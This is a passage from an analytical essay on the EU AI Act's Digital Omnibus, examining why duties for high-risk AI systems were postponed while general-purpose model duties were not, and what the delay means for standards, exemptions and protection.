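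Legal 500 advises companies not to count on a further extension, because the new dates don't depend on standards. The old dates didn't either, and the legislature still moved the fixed statutory date of 2 August 2026 six days before it arrived. Companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than necessary, and those that had waited were proved right. Some will wait again, and if enough of them are unprepared in the autumn of 2027, they will have a good argument for another postponement.

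The Commission did not compare these designs before it proposed one. It published no impact assessment because it said there were no options it could "meaningfully" test and compare. It did estimate that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs. The Council and Parliament then spent months choosing between a condition and a date, which an impact assessment could have compared.

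### Why only one delay led to a postponement

Firms needed each document to exist when their duties began, so the effect of a delay depended on how far ahead of that date the document was due, as well as on the delay's length. The code was 69 days late and the first standard 18 months late. If the standards had been only 69 days late, firms would have had them more than a year before August 2026, and no new law would have been needed. The same delay to the code left developers only weeks to use it, because the legislature had set its deadline just three months before their duties began.

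Those three months also gave the legislature little time to react. The Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, and only 92 days separated the code's deadline from the start of the duties. But a simpler law can pass faster, as in early 2025, when the EU took about seven weeks to postpone some companies' duties to report on sustainability. Lack of time is therefore only part of the answer, because legislators could have postponed the general-purpose duties too if they had agreed to.

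A second possibility is that the high-risk rules affect more firms. Banks, insurers, employers, hospitals and manufacturers all use or sell high-risk systems, while the AI Office sent its first requests for information on general-purpose models to just over 30 companies. When rules affect industry in every member state, firms will complain to every government. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the few general-purpose developers are very rich and had no trouble getting officials to listen.

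Lobbying can't by itself explain why the Commission proposed to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years for both. The Commission refused at once, then proposed the narrower delay four months later. Lobbying may well have helped to change its mind about the high-risk duties. By then, however, the general-purpose duties had already begun, and it is harder to suspend a duty that firms are supposed to be meeting.

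The Commission's consultations can't settle the matter either. The Commission received 718 responses in spring 2025 and 513 in the autumn, and reported broad support for simpler rules and lower compliance costs. But the consultations covered a whole package of digital laws, and respondents tend to have something to gain.

The availability of a substitute for standards is the explanation that best fits the facts. In August 2025 developers of general-purpose models had no harmonised standards, but they had a code that the Commission had accepted and a year without fines. In August 2026 developers of high-risk systems would have had no standards, no common specifications and only draft guidelines on whether the law applied to them. Some countries would have had no authority for them to ask, and regulators could have penalised them from the start. Postponement would have given general-purpose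 developers little that they lacked, while developers of high-risk systems had no other prospect of relief.

The governments in the Council had their own reason to support the postponement. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, notes delays in naming national authorities as well as in publishing standards. Some of the governments that voted for the postponement had therefore contributed to the delays, and the new dates gave them more time to name their authorities. They had no such reason to postpone the general-purpose rules, which the Commission enforces alone.

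With only two cases, and most of these explanations predicting the same result, the comparison can't show how much each one matters. Later events could help. Suppose the Commission requests standards for general-purpose models and they come late while the code is still in use. If having the code as a substitute is what matters, we would expect the legislature not to postpone the duties. If it does postpone them, lobbying or the length of the delay would look like a better explanation.

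### Whether the postponement only bought time

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. She thinks the legislature avoided this problem in the Omnibus, making changes "more cosmetic than real", and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". If she is right, a standard that arrives in 2027 will clarify the requirements but won't make them easier to meet.

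Supporters of the requirements can object to the postponement for the opposite reason. A job applicant whom a biased system rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original law would have provided. Some of this gap in protection will last beyond the delay, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that one unit sold before the date exempts later units of the same type and model. A recruitment tool launched in October 2027 can therefore stay exempt until its design changes significantly, whereas under the original date it would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

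This exemption may matter less for AI than for other products, since developers change their software often and a significant change ends the exemption. But it gives them a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid significant changes, including some that would make a system safer.

Supporters call the postponement necessary. The European Parliament presented it in a press release as a way to prevent legal uncertainty and have standards and other support ready first. That argument is reasonable where a company needs a certificate and no government has approved a body to issue it. However, most of those companies sell regulated products, and their duties were not due until August 2027, so the legislature could have waited longer to see whether the standards arrived. The listed uses had the earlier date of August 2026, but only biometric systems among them can need an outside assessment.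 Developers of the rest can assess their own systems, so complying on time would have been uncertain and expensive for them but possible.

The legislature could have let the duties on listed uses begin in August 2026 and held back the fines for a year or more, as it had already done for general-purpose models. Firms would have had to make a reasonable attempt to comply, regulators would have seen what firms found difficult, and new systems would not have gained the lasting exemption. But a duty can hurt a firm even without fines. A customer might refuse to buy a system whose developer could not prove that it complied, and small companies would have struggled most to prove it without a standard.

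How useful the extra time will be depends mostly on the standards bodies and the Commission. They would have to publish the remaining standards and the final guidelines by 2 June 2027 to give firms with listed uses the six months' notice that the Commission originally thought they needed.
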